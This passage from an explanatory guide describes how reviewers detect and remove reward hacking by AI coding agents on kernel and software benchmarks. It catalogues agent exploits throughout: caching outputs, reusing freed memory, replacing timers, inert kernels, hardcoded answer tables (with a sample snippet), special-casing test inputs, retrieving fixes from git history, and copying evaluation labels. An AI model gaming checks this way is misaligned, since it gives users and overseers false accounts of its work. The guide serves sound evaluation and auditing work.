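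A more targeted change can confirm the mechanism. The fingerprint used 256 numbers from each input, which for the set of 640 matrices is one in every 655,360. The reviewer can alter some numbers that the fingerprint skips, along with their mirror images so that the matrices stay symmetric. The fingerprint would still match, so the cached entry would return the decomposition of the old matrices, which would fail the check if the alteration is large enough. A solver that computes each decomposition afresh would pass.

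A reviewer can start by comparing the time of the first call with the times of repeated calls on the same matrix, since this needs no edit to the submission. A first call of 30 ms followed by calls of 1.2 ms suggests stored answers, but compilation and memory allocation also slow the first call of a solver that computes every answer. To tell these apart, the reviewer can then time a new matrix of the same size and kind. Compilation is over by then, so a solver that computes every answer should stay at its later speed, while one that stores answers should slow down again.

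Times for the individual sets would also have looked odd. A lookup that always samples 256 numbers should take roughly the same time for every set, while the honest solver's times ranged from 0.103 ms for the smallest matrices to 136 ms for a large mixed set.

### A cache tied to memory addresses

A different kind of cache appeared in work on a *mixture-of-experts* layer, the part of a language model that sends each piece of text to a few of many small networks. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a fused kernel, which combines the layer's steps to save time, and compared its speed with that of PyTorch, the standard software library for this kind of computation. In early runs, the kernel sometimes appeared to be more than 1,000 times faster.

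The harness kept its inputs at the same memory addresses on every repetition. An agent had added a cache that identified inputs by address, so after the first repetition the kernel could return the stored output without recomputing it.

How to remove a cache's effect depends on how the cache matches its inputs. If it matches them by address, the reviewer can copy the data to a new address, which forces the kernel to compute again and gives an ablated time. Putting new data at the old address also exposes the trick, but the cache then returns a wrong answer, so the reviewer gets a failed test instead of a time. The GPU MODE harness did copy its matrices between the untimed call and the timed ones, but a copy has the same contents, so copying doesn't defeat a cache that matches inputs by a fingerprint of their contents.

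Lin and colleagues' harness copies its inputs and moves them by 256 bytes in memory on each repetition. To detect caches that recognise inputs by their contents, they rely partly on a language model that reads the code before it runs. The GPU MODE entry would have got past the address changes, so detecting it would have depended on the language model.

After finding the cache, Luo, Li and colleagues told their agents not to recognise inputs by identity, reuse results across repetitions or take other shortcuts tied to the test samples. If a gain came from a cache that would be legitimate in real use, the agents had to report separate times for an empty cache and a full one. The finished kernel was 92.68 times faster than PyTorch.

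The agents kept improving the kernel between the two measurements, so the drop from over 1,000 to 92.68 does not isolate the effect of the cache. Nobody on the team reviewed or edited the kernel code, so the rules in the agents' instructions are limited evidence that the final figure is free of exploits. Better evidence comes from an official contest, whose organisers measured the kernel at 1.71 times the speed of FlashInfer, an established library. In the team's own tests, the kernel was 92.68 times faster than PyTorch and FlashInfer was 47.08 times faster, so the kernel ran at about twice FlashInfer's speed.

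A speedup above 1,000 times isn't proof of a trick, though. The same team reports a speedup of 1,101 times for a kernel that selects the 2,048 highest-scoring items from a list. When a list has 2,048 items or fewer, the kernel returns them all without scoring any, while the PyTorch version still computes every score. More than half of the contest's 128 test cases had lists this short. The shortcut is correct for every such list, and the speedup should hold on new inputs of the same sizes.

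### Comparing a time with the hardware's limit

A reviewer can rule out some claims without running anything. A processor can do only so many arithmetic operations a second and move only so many bytes, so every computation has a minimum time:

minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second)

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* calculates the shortest possible time for multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. The multiplication takes about 2 × 4,096³ operations, or 137 billion. An NVIDIA H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion a second in the 16-bit format used, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 ms. Reading both matrices and writing the result takes at least 0.03 ms, so the arithmetic sets the limit. Any kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 ms has skipped some of the work or done some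 that the timer didn't measure. Even a time very close to the limit is suspicious, because the calculation assumes perfect use of the hardware, which real programs don't achieve.

Lin and colleagues calculate such a limit for every problem in their benchmark. If a submission beats it, they inspect both the submission and the limit, because either could be wrong. They calculate the limit from the shapes of the inputs and ignore the values. A submission can legitimately do less work when the values have helpful structure, as with the matrices whose factors were all close to 1 or −1.

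A time above the limit doesn't show that a submission is legitimate. For the 640 matrices of 512 by 512, reading the input and writing the eigenvectors moves about 1.34 billion bytes. At the B200's 8 trillion bytes a second, that takes 0.17 ms, so a time of 1.2 ms would have passed this check. A limit based on arithmetic would be stricter, but the reviewer would need to know the fewest operations that any eigendecomposition method could use.

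Most of the measured time also has to be computation. The Stanford lab found dozens of KernelBench problems that ran in microseconds, where the fixed time needed to start a kernel could exceed the time spent on everything else. Removing a trick from such a kernel might barely change its measured time. The lab enlarged the problems so that most would take between 1 and 15 ms. One simple operation went from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms.

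### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. The company claimed that common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster than in PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Sakana had already thrown out some early results after discovering that the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

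Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* describes one user who tested the system's output and measured a threefold slowdown. The claimed speedup for that kernel was about 150 times, so the two results differ by a factor of about 450, far more than a different machine or ordinary timing noise could explain. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI attributed the discrepancy to a subtle mistake in Sakana's original code.

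Sakana apologised and, in a statement Halfacree quotes, admitted that its system had exploited the evaluation code's memory handling and had sometimes bypassed the correctness check. The Stanford lab lists a memory trick among the common ones on KernelBench. The harness first runs the PyTorch version to get the right answer, then frees the memory that held it. A kernel that allocates memory and writes nothing to it may get the same block, which still contains the right answer.

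Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, remove this trick by keeping the reference answer in memory until the check is complete, so the submission cannot be given that memory. Removing this trick has a different effect from removing a cache. Without its stored answers, the eigensolver entry would be slow but correct, while a kernel that relied on leftover memory would return incorrect output and fail the check.

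According to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report, Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said the true improvement in preliminary results was "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or between 1.1 and 2 times as fast. Seven months after the announcement, Lange, Sun and colleagues from the company published a fuller account, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). Their newer system averaged a speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. When they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the kernels that exploited loopholes had apparent speedups of 50 to 120 times.

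The 1.49 figure agrees with Ha's estimate, but it comes from dropping tasks and averaging the rest. Lange and colleagues didn't remove the exploit from each affected kernel and retime the kernel, so the figure doesn't measure how fast those kernels would have been without the exploit. The figure is also for a different system from the one behind the February claim.

A reviewer may have to drop a task when the task itself is faulty. Tam and colleagues found a KernelBench problem whose correct output is zero for every input. A kernel that returns zeros passes without computing anything, and new inputs would not expose it. To keep this problem, the reviewer would need to change it so that its output varied. To make loopholes harder to exploit, Lange and colleagues built robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests each kernel with several input configurations and starting states, where KernelBench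 had used a single input configuration.

### Lower precision, replaced timers and hidden work

Lin and colleagues had AI agents optimise the SOL-ExecBench problems and rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for using tricks. Four types of trick accounted for most of the rejections.

| Trick | Submissions | Share of all submissions | What the reviewer restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision | 259 | 6.4% | The required precision |
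| Replaced timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | The original functions |
| Work on an untimed stream | 100 | 2.5% | A timer that waits for all the work |
| Reused outputs | 67 | 1.6% | A new input for every timed call |

The counts come from automatic checks during the run and from a language model that read the code, so they don't show how much time each trick saved.

Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers is faster but less exact than on 32-bit numbers, so a kernel can save time by doing a 32-bit problem in 16 bits and converting the result back at the end. Whether it passes depends on the tolerance of the check. In the common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart, so rounding a value in that range can shift it by up to about 0.0005. A single rounding would pass the check in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026), which accepts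 errors below 0.001. It would usually fail the check used by Lange and colleagues, which allows only 0.00001.

Tightening the tolerance shows that a submission is too inexact, but to measure how much speed the low precision provided, the reviewer has to change the arithmetic back to 32 bits and time the kernel again. The task's rules may also allow low precision. Lin and colleagues permit it inside a kernel if the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance, because some problems don't need all 32 bits.

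A submission can also change the precision setting for the whole process, including the PyTorch baseline it is timed against. It could then gain speed by making its own arithmetic less exact, or raise its speedup ratio by slowing PyTorch down. To prevent this, Tam and colleagues restore the required settings before timing PyTorch and reject submissions that alter them.

A submission that runs in the same process as the harness can replace the function that reads the timer with one that returns a small number. To detect this, Lin and colleagues compare the memory addresses of important functions before and after the submission runs. A reviewer can then restore the original functions and repeat the measurement, or time the work from a separate process that the submission cannot alter. The kernel may still be good, in which case the ablated score is its real running time.

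A graphics processor takes its instructions from queues called streams. If the timer measures one stream and the kernel runs on another, the timer can stop while the kernel is still working, but the answer is ready by the time the checker reads it. Making the timer wait until every stream has finished includes the missing work in the measurement. Some agents achieved the same effect with a placeholder that computed its contents only when the checker compared it with the right answer. To prevent this, the harness has to require a finished result before it stops the timer.

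Lin and colleagues describe one submission that waiting longer would not have exposed. It used a feature that records a sequence of GPU instructions and replays them later. The recording pass filled the output with correct values, but the recording was empty because of the way the kernel handled streams. Each timed replay therefore did nothing and left those values in place. Wiping the output before every replay and checking it afterwards would make such a submission fail.

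### Custom code that does nothing

In other submissions, the advertised kernel plays no part in the result. Tehrani and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write faster kernels, saw the model produce six versions of this:

- a submission that calls the standard PyTorch operation and has no custom kernel doing the work
- a kernel that copies the standard operation's result
- a kernel that adds zeros or multiplies by ones
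- a kernel that runs but whose output the program ignores
- a kernel in a branch of the program that never executes
- a kernel that the program defines but never calls

Their scoring formula helps explain why this would earn reward. A kernel that failed to compile or gave a wrong answer received 0. A correct one received σ(1 + s − 1.8), where s is its speedup over the standard compiler and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Correct code that only matched the standard compiler's speed, with s = 1, received σ(0.2), or about 0.55. Handing the job to existing software was therefore a safe way to earn more than half of the maximum reward.

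To test for inactive code, the reviewer removes the custom kernel and passes its input straight to the next step. If the program never used the kernel, the answer and the time will stay the same. If the kernel only copied data or added zeros, the answer will stay the same and the program may run slightly faster.

The reviewer can also make the kernel return nonsense. If the submission still passes, it wasn't using the kernel's output. This test wouldn't expose the copying kernel, because that kernel's output does reach the final answer, so the reviewer should try the bypass too.

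Tehrani and colleagues look for such code without running it. Their program starts at the submission's entry point, follows every name the code mentions, and rejects the submission if it never reaches a custom kernel. This catches a kernel that nothing calls. It would miss a kernel that adds zeros or one in a branch that never executes, because the code still mentions both. The researchers also use a language model to review the code for those cases.

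The meaning of an unchanged time depends on what the reviewer removed. If the reviewer deleted a suspected cache, the result supports the submission. But if the time stays the same without the kernel that supposedly made the program fast, the explanation for the speed is wrong, although the measured time may be accurate. If the submission only ever matched PyTorch, there is no speedup to explain. If it still appears three times faster than PyTorch, the gain has some other source, and the reviewer should check the timer, the precision settings and the stored results.

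## Hardcoded outputs and special treatment of test inputs

A cache can return an answer only after the code has processed that input once. Some submissions don't need that first call, because the agent has written the expected answers into the code, or has written code that detects the test inputs and handles them differently from all others. Restarting the process or clearing saved files doesn't disable these exploits. The reviewer has to find the values that came from the tests, or run the code on inputs it has no stored answer or special case for.

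### Finding the values and taking them out

Suppose an agent has to write a function that converts a duration such as "1h30m" into minutes. The starting version understands only whole hours and passes 8 of the 20 tests. The agent's version passes all 20:

```python
KNOWN = {"1d": 1440, "2d4h": 3120, "1d30m": 1470, "3d2h15m": 4455}

def to_minutes(text):
    if text in KNOWN:
        return KNOWN[text]
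    hours, minutes = 0, text
    if "h" in text:
        hours, minutes = text.split("h")
    return 60 * int(hours) + int(minutes.rstrip("m") or 0)
```

The last four lines are a real parser for hours and minutes, but they can't parse days. The four tests that include days pass only because their answers are in the table at the top.

The reviewer first collects the submission's *literals*, the values written directly into the code, and the contents of any data files included with it. A parser does this better than a text search because it also recognises 3120 written as 0xC30. The reviewer then compares the literals and file contents with the test inputs and expected outputs. *PERFOPT-Bench* supplies a prompt for auditing submissions that adds some less obvious things to look for, including hashes, random seeds, input sizes, file paths and the number of times the harness calls a function.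 Hashes matter because a submission can use one to recognise an input without containing the input.

Many of the matches will be innocent, so how the code uses a value is usually better evidence than the match itself. The 60 in the last line is also the expected answer for "1h", but it is there because an hour has 60 minutes. A legitimate version that handled days would probably also contain 1440, but it would multiply the number of days by it. This submission returns 1440 when the input is "1d".

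If a submission has *k* different literals, the tests have *m* different answers, and both could fall anywhere in a range of *N* values, about *km/N* literals should match an answer by chance. With 200 literals and 50 answers, all below 1,000, that is 10 matches. If the values run up to a billion, the expected number is 0.00001, so even one match needs explaining. Real code favours small round numbers, so the formula underestimates chance matches among those.

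The explanation may be in the task description or the starting code. If the description specifies the wording of an error message, that wording should appear in the tests and in every correct solution. If the wording appears only in a hidden test file, as in the case from Jain's audit, the agent probably did not come up with it independently.

Once a match looks suspicious, the reviewer replaces the branch that uses it with the general path, in this case by deleting the two lines that read the table, so every input goes to the parser. The reviewer then scores both versions on the original tests and on 20 new ones with the same mix of hours, minutes and days.

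| Version | Original tests passed | New tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Submission as delivered | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Submission without the table | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The ablated score is 16, so the residual gain is 8 of the claimed 12 tests. The new tests help check the edit. If the edited submission had passed 16 of the original tests but only 11 of the new ones, either another part of the code would depend on the original inputs or the new tests would be harder. Running a known honest solution on both sets would help distinguish these explanations.

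### Changing the input instead of the code

The reviewer could have exposed the table without touching the code, by changing the input "2d4h" to "2d5h". The submission crashes on the new input because the parser tries to read "2d5" as a number of hours. Since the reviewer didn't change the code, the crash must come from the submission itself. The reviewer also doesn't have to identify the lines that implement the trick, which may be difficult when they are spread across a large program or hidden in compiled code.

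A small change to a test input often makes the correct answer easy to work out. Adding an hour to a duration should add 60 minutes to the output, so the reviewer can check the new output against the old one without a reference solution. A similar change to an input that nobody suspects, such as "1h30m" to "1h40m", serves as a control. If both changed inputs fail, the fault may be in the new tests.

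On a speed task, the program may still answer the changed input correctly but more slowly, so the reviewer has to check run times as well as test results.

Some exploits have no hardcoded literal or separate branch to delete. After its researchers discovered shortcuts, *PERFOPT-Bench* adopted stricter task rules. One rule requires a dictionary lookup to return a value the program inserted, not one computed from the key. If a benchmark always stored twice the key, for example, a lookup could double the key and return the right answer without storing anything. To remove this shortcut from the code, a reviewer would have to write a working dictionary, but changing the benchmark to store random values would expose it immediately.

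The changed input still has to be difficult in the same way as the original. Consider a function that calls a number *n* prime if dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. This shortcut wrongly classifies 561 (3 × 11 × 17) as prime, so an agent that saw 561 in the tests might add a line saying that 561 isn't prime. Changing the input to 562 wouldn't expose the added line, because the shortcut correctly rejects even numbers above 2. A better choice is 341, another composite number that the shortcut misclassifies as prime.

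Changing inputs also can't give the ablated score on the original tests, which a reviewer may need for comparison with a published result.

### TestJack's checklist

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that audits submissions one at a time and tries to write a new test that each one fails. It first makes three copies of the repository: one with the agent's patch, one with the reference solution, and one with no patch. If a test passes on the unpatched copy, passing it is no evidence that the patch works.

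Next, a language-model agent splits the task description into separate requirements and notes whether the existing tests cover each one and whether the patch implements it. The agent also looks for branches that the tests never run. In the duration example, if the table had contained every test input, the tests would never have run the parser, and the reviewer could not have used the 20 passes to judge whether it worked.

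The agent also checks for five kinds of cheating, which a human reviewer can use as a list:

- expected values written into the code
- special handling of inputs that appear in the tests
- code that detects whether it is running in a test environment
- tampering with the harness
- unfinished functions behind a part that the tests do exercise

For every suspected problem, the agent writes a test that the patch should fail and the reference solution should pass. A second agent decides whether the task description asks for the behaviour being tested. It isn't allowed to infer requirements from the reference solution, which contains many incidental choices that another correct solution could make differently. The audit rejects a submission only if at least one test meets these conditions.

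Yao and colleagues applied the audit to 4,487 submissions that had passed their benchmarks' tests, and it rejected 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. It rejected 7.6% of those on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% of those on DeepSWE, which has handwritten tests.

These are violations of the task's requirements, so their frequency is not a rate of gaming. One rejected patch went wrong when a program assigned a reversed list to itself, which looks like an ordinary oversight. Another had to produce a compressed file smaller than an earlier one. When the file came out too large, the code cut bytes off the end until it was smaller, which made it impossible to decompress. The official test checked only the file's length, so testing with new inputs would not have exposed this patch. The reviewer would have had to remove the cutting step or check that the file could be decompressed.

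### The PERFOPT-Bench audit

*PERFOPT-Bench* asks agents to speed up correct but slow C programs of 11,000 to 300,000 lines. It has 12 tasks and tests seven *stacks*, each a language model combined with the framework that lets it edit files and run commands. The agents never saw the hidden correctness tests or the reference solution.

| Stack | Tasks won | Average speedup (geometric mean) | Tasks with a valid result |
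|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode + GPT-5.5 | 4 | 9.2 | 11 |
| Codex + GPT-5.5 | 4 | 8.2 | 12 |
| OpenCode + Opus 4.7 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 12 |
| Claude Code + Opus 4.7 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 12 |
| OpenCode + GLM-5.1 | 0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| OpenCode + Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 5.7 | 12 |
| OpenCode + DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0 | 3.1 | 12 |

These figures come from after the audit. In the first round, a few speedups seemed far too large for ordinary optimisation to explain. An automated screen flagged the suspicious results, and a performance expert examined them along with the agents' transcripts, the code and the measurement logs. In one representative case, the agent had studied how the final test code exercised the program and then tailored the program to it, without changing the test code itself.

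The audit found seven shortcuts. The two largest differences between raw and final speedups, shown below, use the pairing in *PERFOPT-Bench and the Performance-Optimisation Gap* (Vaughan, 2026), a commentary on the benchmark.

| Task | Stack | Shortcut | Raw speedup | Final speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse solver | Codex + GPT-5.5 | Answer synthesis | 492.8 | 13.1 |
| Sparse solver | OpenCode + Kimi K2.6 | Answer synthesis | Not logged | 1.0 |
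| Embedded database | OpenCode + GPT-5.5 | Semantic bypass | 107.9 | 1.2 |
| Embedded database | Codex + GPT-5.5 | Semantic bypass | Not logged | 1.1 |
| Text processor | OpenCode + GPT-5.5 | Answer synthesis | Not logged | 11.9 |
| Text processor | Codex + GPT-5.5 | Answer synthesis and altered output | Not logged | 10.3 |
| Climate model | OpenCode + GPT-5.5 | Substituted build files | 110 | Discarded |

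Vaughan defines *answer synthesis* as computing or writing down the expected outputs in advance, and *semantic bypass* as restructuring the program to skip the work the benchmark was meant to measure. On the climate model, the agent replaced the compiled program or the files that went into it.

The last two columns come from separate attempts, the second under stricter rules, so 13.1 is not what remained of the 492.8 once the trick was gone. The researchers discarded the outputs that used shortcuts, added rules to the task description and evaluated the stacks again. The new rules told the agents not to analyse or replace the benchmark program, hardcode its sizes, seeds or expected results, or intercept the functions that print results or read the clock. They also warned that the final evaluation might use a different hidden benchmark. The residual gain of the original sparse-solver submission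 is unknown, though it was zero if that submission only produced prepared answers.

Chance may also account for much of the final figures, because each is from a single run. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 achieved a speedup of 23.2 on a data-storage task in the main results. Its first attempts at the same task in a separate small experiment reached only 1.65 and 2.39. That experiment's tight budget might explain some of the difference, but a second run of the sparse solver could plausibly have given a result far from 13.1.

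The two sparse-solver rows still show that a reviewer can infer very little about what an agent could have done honestly from the trick its submission used. Both stacks synthesised answers on the same task, but under the stricter rules one reached a speedup of 13.1 and the other achieved none.

The treatment of the discarded result also affects the averages. OpenCode with GPT-5.5 has no valid score on the climate model, so its 9.2 average covers only the other 11 tasks. Counting the missing task as no speedup would lower the average to about 7.6. Anyone who publishes an average after an audit should say how they handled discarded results.

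### What held-out tests add

A reviewer can also score the submission on a set of tests that the agent never saw, instead of altering inputs one at a time. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can see tests that exercise each required feature separately, and the held-out tests combine those features. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

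In the clearest case, an agent building a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table indexed by a hash of each program's source. Its "compiler" looked up the hash and produced code that printed the recorded output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program managing the run kept the lookup table because it scored higher. Removing the table from the final submission would leave almost nothing, even though the agent could write a partly working compiler. A reviewer with access to earlier versions should score them too, as long as the report makes clear that they are different submissions.

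On a database task, a submission passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, without any deliberate trick. It handled each kind of query in separate code, and those parts couldn't share information when one query needed several of them. Zhao and colleagues define any positive gap between visible and held-out pass rates as gaming, but they describe this one as a natural result of working through one feature at a time, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare.

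Their held-out tests are probably also harder than the visible ones. When the researchers let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9, while on the C compiler it grew by 25 points. The agents may not have known that the database's features had to work together, and they may have been unable to make the compiler's features do so. A reviewer looking for hardcoded answers would do better to keep the structure of the visible tests and change only their contents. The lookup-table compiler would fail those tests, and the database would most likely pass them.

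The largest gaps also seem to increase with the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those with solutions above 25,000 lines. The largest gaps tended to grow by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Held-out tests may add little to a careful reading of the code if the goal is only to detect cheating. According to Zhao and colleagues, language-model judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did in *EvilGenie*, a 2025 benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld that gives agents the opportunity to manipulate tests. This is plausible because a submission that contains both a table of test answers and a complete general method will pass the held-out tests, while an honest submission with a bug may fail them. A judge can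 tell the two apart by reading the code. The reviewer still needs the held-out score or an edited copy of the code to measure how many points the table added.

Held-out tests also work better when their writer can see the submission. Yao and colleagues compared their audit, TestJack, with SWE-ABS, a system that strengthens a task's tests before seeing any submission. On three benchmarks, SWE-ABS's tests caught only 9.9% of the submissions that TestJack's individual audits had rejected. A version of TestJack that audited a sample of submissions and reused the resulting tests on all the others for the same task caught 72.4%. However, only about half of its rejections matched those of the individual audits. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions, since a test that is fair to one submission may require something of another that the description didn't clearly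 specify.

### GSO and repository optimisation

GSO's tasks are based on speedups that programmers made in real repositories. *GSO* (2025) describes an automated process that generates performance tests and runs them across a repository's history. According to Epoch AI's *GSO* page, the agent receives the code from before the human improvement and has to make it faster. GSO's hack-adjusted leaderboard penalises patches that a model judges to be exploits.

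Vaughan (2026) gives hack-adjusted GSO scores for PerfAgent, a system that measures where a program spends its time and passes a summary to the agent. PerfAgent scored 39.2% (40 of 102 tasks), compared with 16.7% (17 of 102) for agents that were only told to take such measurements themselves. These figures come from a secondary account, and without the unadjusted scores we can't tell how many patches the judge removed from either total.

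The adjustment matters for a system like PerfAgent, which makes up to five attempts at each task and keeps the fastest patch that passes the correctness tests. If one of the five patches special-cased the benchmark's input and the other four were legitimate, this rule would select the exploit, much as the search program on SpecBench selected the lookup table.

Vaughan (2026) notes in another post that GSO also changed its judge model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in April 2026. Adjusted scores from before and after that date may differ because the two models classify hacks differently.

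A reviewer who doubts the judge can remove the suspected special case from a GSO patch and time the patch again, but should use the machine type that produced the original score. *The Performance Optimisation Measurement Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues replayed the official patches, only 39 of the 102 remained valid on every type of machine. So even an expert's patch can fail a re-run when nothing has been removed from it.

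### Where tuning ends and gaming begins

Programmers often tune software to the work they expect it to do. In *profile-guided optimisation*, a developer or compiler records how a program runs on typical inputs and speeds up the most common paths. An agent that studies a benchmark and adapts the program to it does something very similar, and people disagree about when this stops being legitimate engineering.

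*PERFOPT-Bench* draws the line where the agent treats the benchmark's inputs, checking procedure or expected outputs as part of the solution. It requires a gain to survive equivalent new data, which rules out a table of answers but doesn't specify how much the data may change. This matters because nearly every tuned program shows a smaller gain if the new workload is different enough.

Some cases are difficult to judge, such as a program that processes data in blocks sized for inputs of 4,096 rows. It gives correct answers for any number of rows and runs just as fast on new data with 4,096 rows, but it loses much of its speed advantage at 5,000. The stricter *PERFOPT-Bench* contract forbids writing the workload's size into the code, so a reviewer who applied it literally would reject the program. Vaughan suggests allowing caches and precomputed results if the software would also use them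 in production. That rule, if extended to block sizes, would allow the program wherever the real inputs have 4,096 rows.

Neither rule suits every task. The contract protects a claim about general skill, but it may prohibit an optimisation that the user would want. The production rule fits a claim about one deployment, but it requires information about real use that benchmarks often lack. The task description can settle more of these arguments for correctness than for speed, because descriptions of speed tasks often just ask for faster code. For correctness, Yao and colleagues rely on the description alone.

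A condition in the code is easier to defend if it tests for a property that matters to the problem, such as whether a list is already sorted, because it can help on inputs that nobody has seen. The kernel that returned every item from a short list had this kind of condition. A test for one particular file or hash helps only when that exact input comes back. The test for a block size of 4,096 falls between these, which is why the *PERFOPT-Bench* audit relied so heavily on the judgement of the one expert who reviewed the suspicious cases. Some borderline cases remain open to interpretation, according to the paper.

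The researchers also resist treating every shortcut as a plain failure, since an agent that finds one may be searching harder than the others. Their own results offer some support for this, because Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 13.1 after the stricter re-run, the best sparse-solver result of any stack. That is a reasonable argument for the agent's ability, but it doesn't validate the submission that scored 492.8, which has to be judged on its own code.

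A reviewer can often narrow the dispute by measuring on inputs that differ from the original test to varying degrees. For the program with fixed blocks, the reviewer could time it on the original data, on new data with 4,096 rows, and on data with other numbers of rows that the task allows. If the speedups are 20, 19 and 6, the claim "20 times faster" is close to correct only when limited to inputs with 4,096 rows. Readers who disagree about the boundary can still agree on the three measurements.

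## Leaked answer files and looked-up solutions

A reviewer can find a hardcoded answer in a submission and delete it, but when an agent looks up a solution, there may be nothing to delete except the solution itself. Suppose a program crashes on an empty list, and its maintainers fixed this years ago by adding one line. An agent finds their fix online and adds the same line. The line is correct, and an agent that hadn't looked it up might have written it too. If the reviewer deletes the line, the patch fails, but any patch fails without its fix, so the failure doesn't show whether the agent needed to look up the solution.

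Besides copying the line, the agent learned which file to change and what was wrong, and editing the finished patch can't remove that knowledge. The usual remedy is a fresh run with the source *sealed*, so that the agent can't reach the answer. If the reviewer has saved copies of the workspace and the conversation, they can restart the agent just before it opened the answer and keep the work it had already done.

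A replay is still enough if the submission itself opens the leaked file whenever it runs. For example, a prediction script may read the correct labels from an evaluation file and print them. Once the reviewer removes the labels, the script has to predict or fail. The reviewer should therefore find out whether the agent read the answer, whether the submission reads it, or both.

### Sealing the sources

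The transcript usually shows which source the agent used. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the evidence for each. Downloading a ".patch" file suggests that the agent took a published fix. Searching the web for the exact title of a bug report suggests that it was looking for one, and searching all of a repository's saved versions suggests that it was looking for the fix there.

Sealing only the source that the transcript shows the agent using is risky, because the agent may look for the answer elsewhere. In Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the developers had cleaned the local history of a task based on Django, a web framework. The agent then tried to copy the whole Django repository from GitHub and search that copy's history.

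A repository's history can leak the answer. Git, the standard version-control program, saves each state of a project as a *commit*. A benchmark built from real bugs gives the agent the commit from before the fix, but the agent's copy of the repository may also contain later commits, including the fix. Deleting the branch that leads to these commits isn't enough, because Git keeps them until it prunes them, and an agent can find them through the reflog, Git's log of earlier positions.

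Jain's strict harness deletes the whole history before the agent starts and creates a new repository with a single commit. It restores the original history only for scoring, so that the tests run as usual. Superconductor, which also benchmarks coding agents, keeps the history up to the starting commit. Its cleanup step deletes all other branches and links to outside copies, empties the reflog and prunes every commit that nothing points to. Epoch AI removes all history after the original bug report, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

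Deleting all the commits is harder to get wrong, but keeping the older ones preserves legitimate help, since programmers often consult a project's history to understand its code. With either method, the reviewer can check that the fix is inaccessible by looking up its commit identifier in Git, which should report that no such commit exists.

The simplest way to prevent online lookups is to block all network access, as Epoch AI does. Some tasks have to install packages while they run, so Jain blocks everything except a list of package registries. This can still expose the fix, because a registry may carry a later release of the project under repair.

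Leftover files are easy to overlook because nobody put them there as answers. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model copying a missing function from a folder of build output. In another task, the model recovered the code from a second source directory and then repaired the import errors. *Maco-RL* removed build output, parallel source directories and any installed copies of the target project. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that agents on SWE-bench Pro could also reach hidden test files and answer files inside the environment. Before a fresh run, a reviewer can search the whole file system for a distinctive line from the known fix.

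A file that doesn't contain the answer can also prompt an agent to look for it. In one of Jain's cases, the agent had to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a program that processes structured data. The environment included a newer copy of jq without the bug. When the agent couldn't reproduce the bug, it inferred that somebody had already fixed it, which pushed it towards searching for the fix.

### Evaluation labels

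In machine-learning tasks, the leaked answers are often the labels that the harness uses to score predictions. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentPressureBench, a set of 34 such tasks, to study what agents do with these labels. The agent's workspace contains a public evaluation set with its labels. A simulated user reports the public score and asks for a better one, for up to 30 rounds. The harness also scores each version on a private set that the agent never sees.

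In 403 of 1,326 runs, agents used the public labels as a shortcut in at least one round. They copied the labels in 52.6% of the rounds where they took this shortcut and trained on them in 47.0%, doing both in some rounds. In a smaller pilot study, two models reached 100% accuracy on the public set in all ten runs but averaged about 81% on the private set.

How the reviewer removes the exploit depends on how the submission used the labels. If it copies them, the reviewer blanks the labels and reruns the script, and if it trained on them, the reviewer retrains it without those examples. A perfect score makes copying easy to suspect, but a model trained on the labels may only score unusually well. In the exploitative rounds, the GPT models mostly copied labels and the Claude models mostly trained on them.

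Some agents instead used the labels to choose their settings. Deleting the labels afterwards doesn't undo those choices, just as deleting a browser history doesn't remove a copied fix from a patch. Scoring the submission on private data, as AgentPressureBench does, removes the benefit in all three cases. For a fresh run, the reviewer should keep the labels out of the workspace.

### What the SWE-bench Pro re-runs imply

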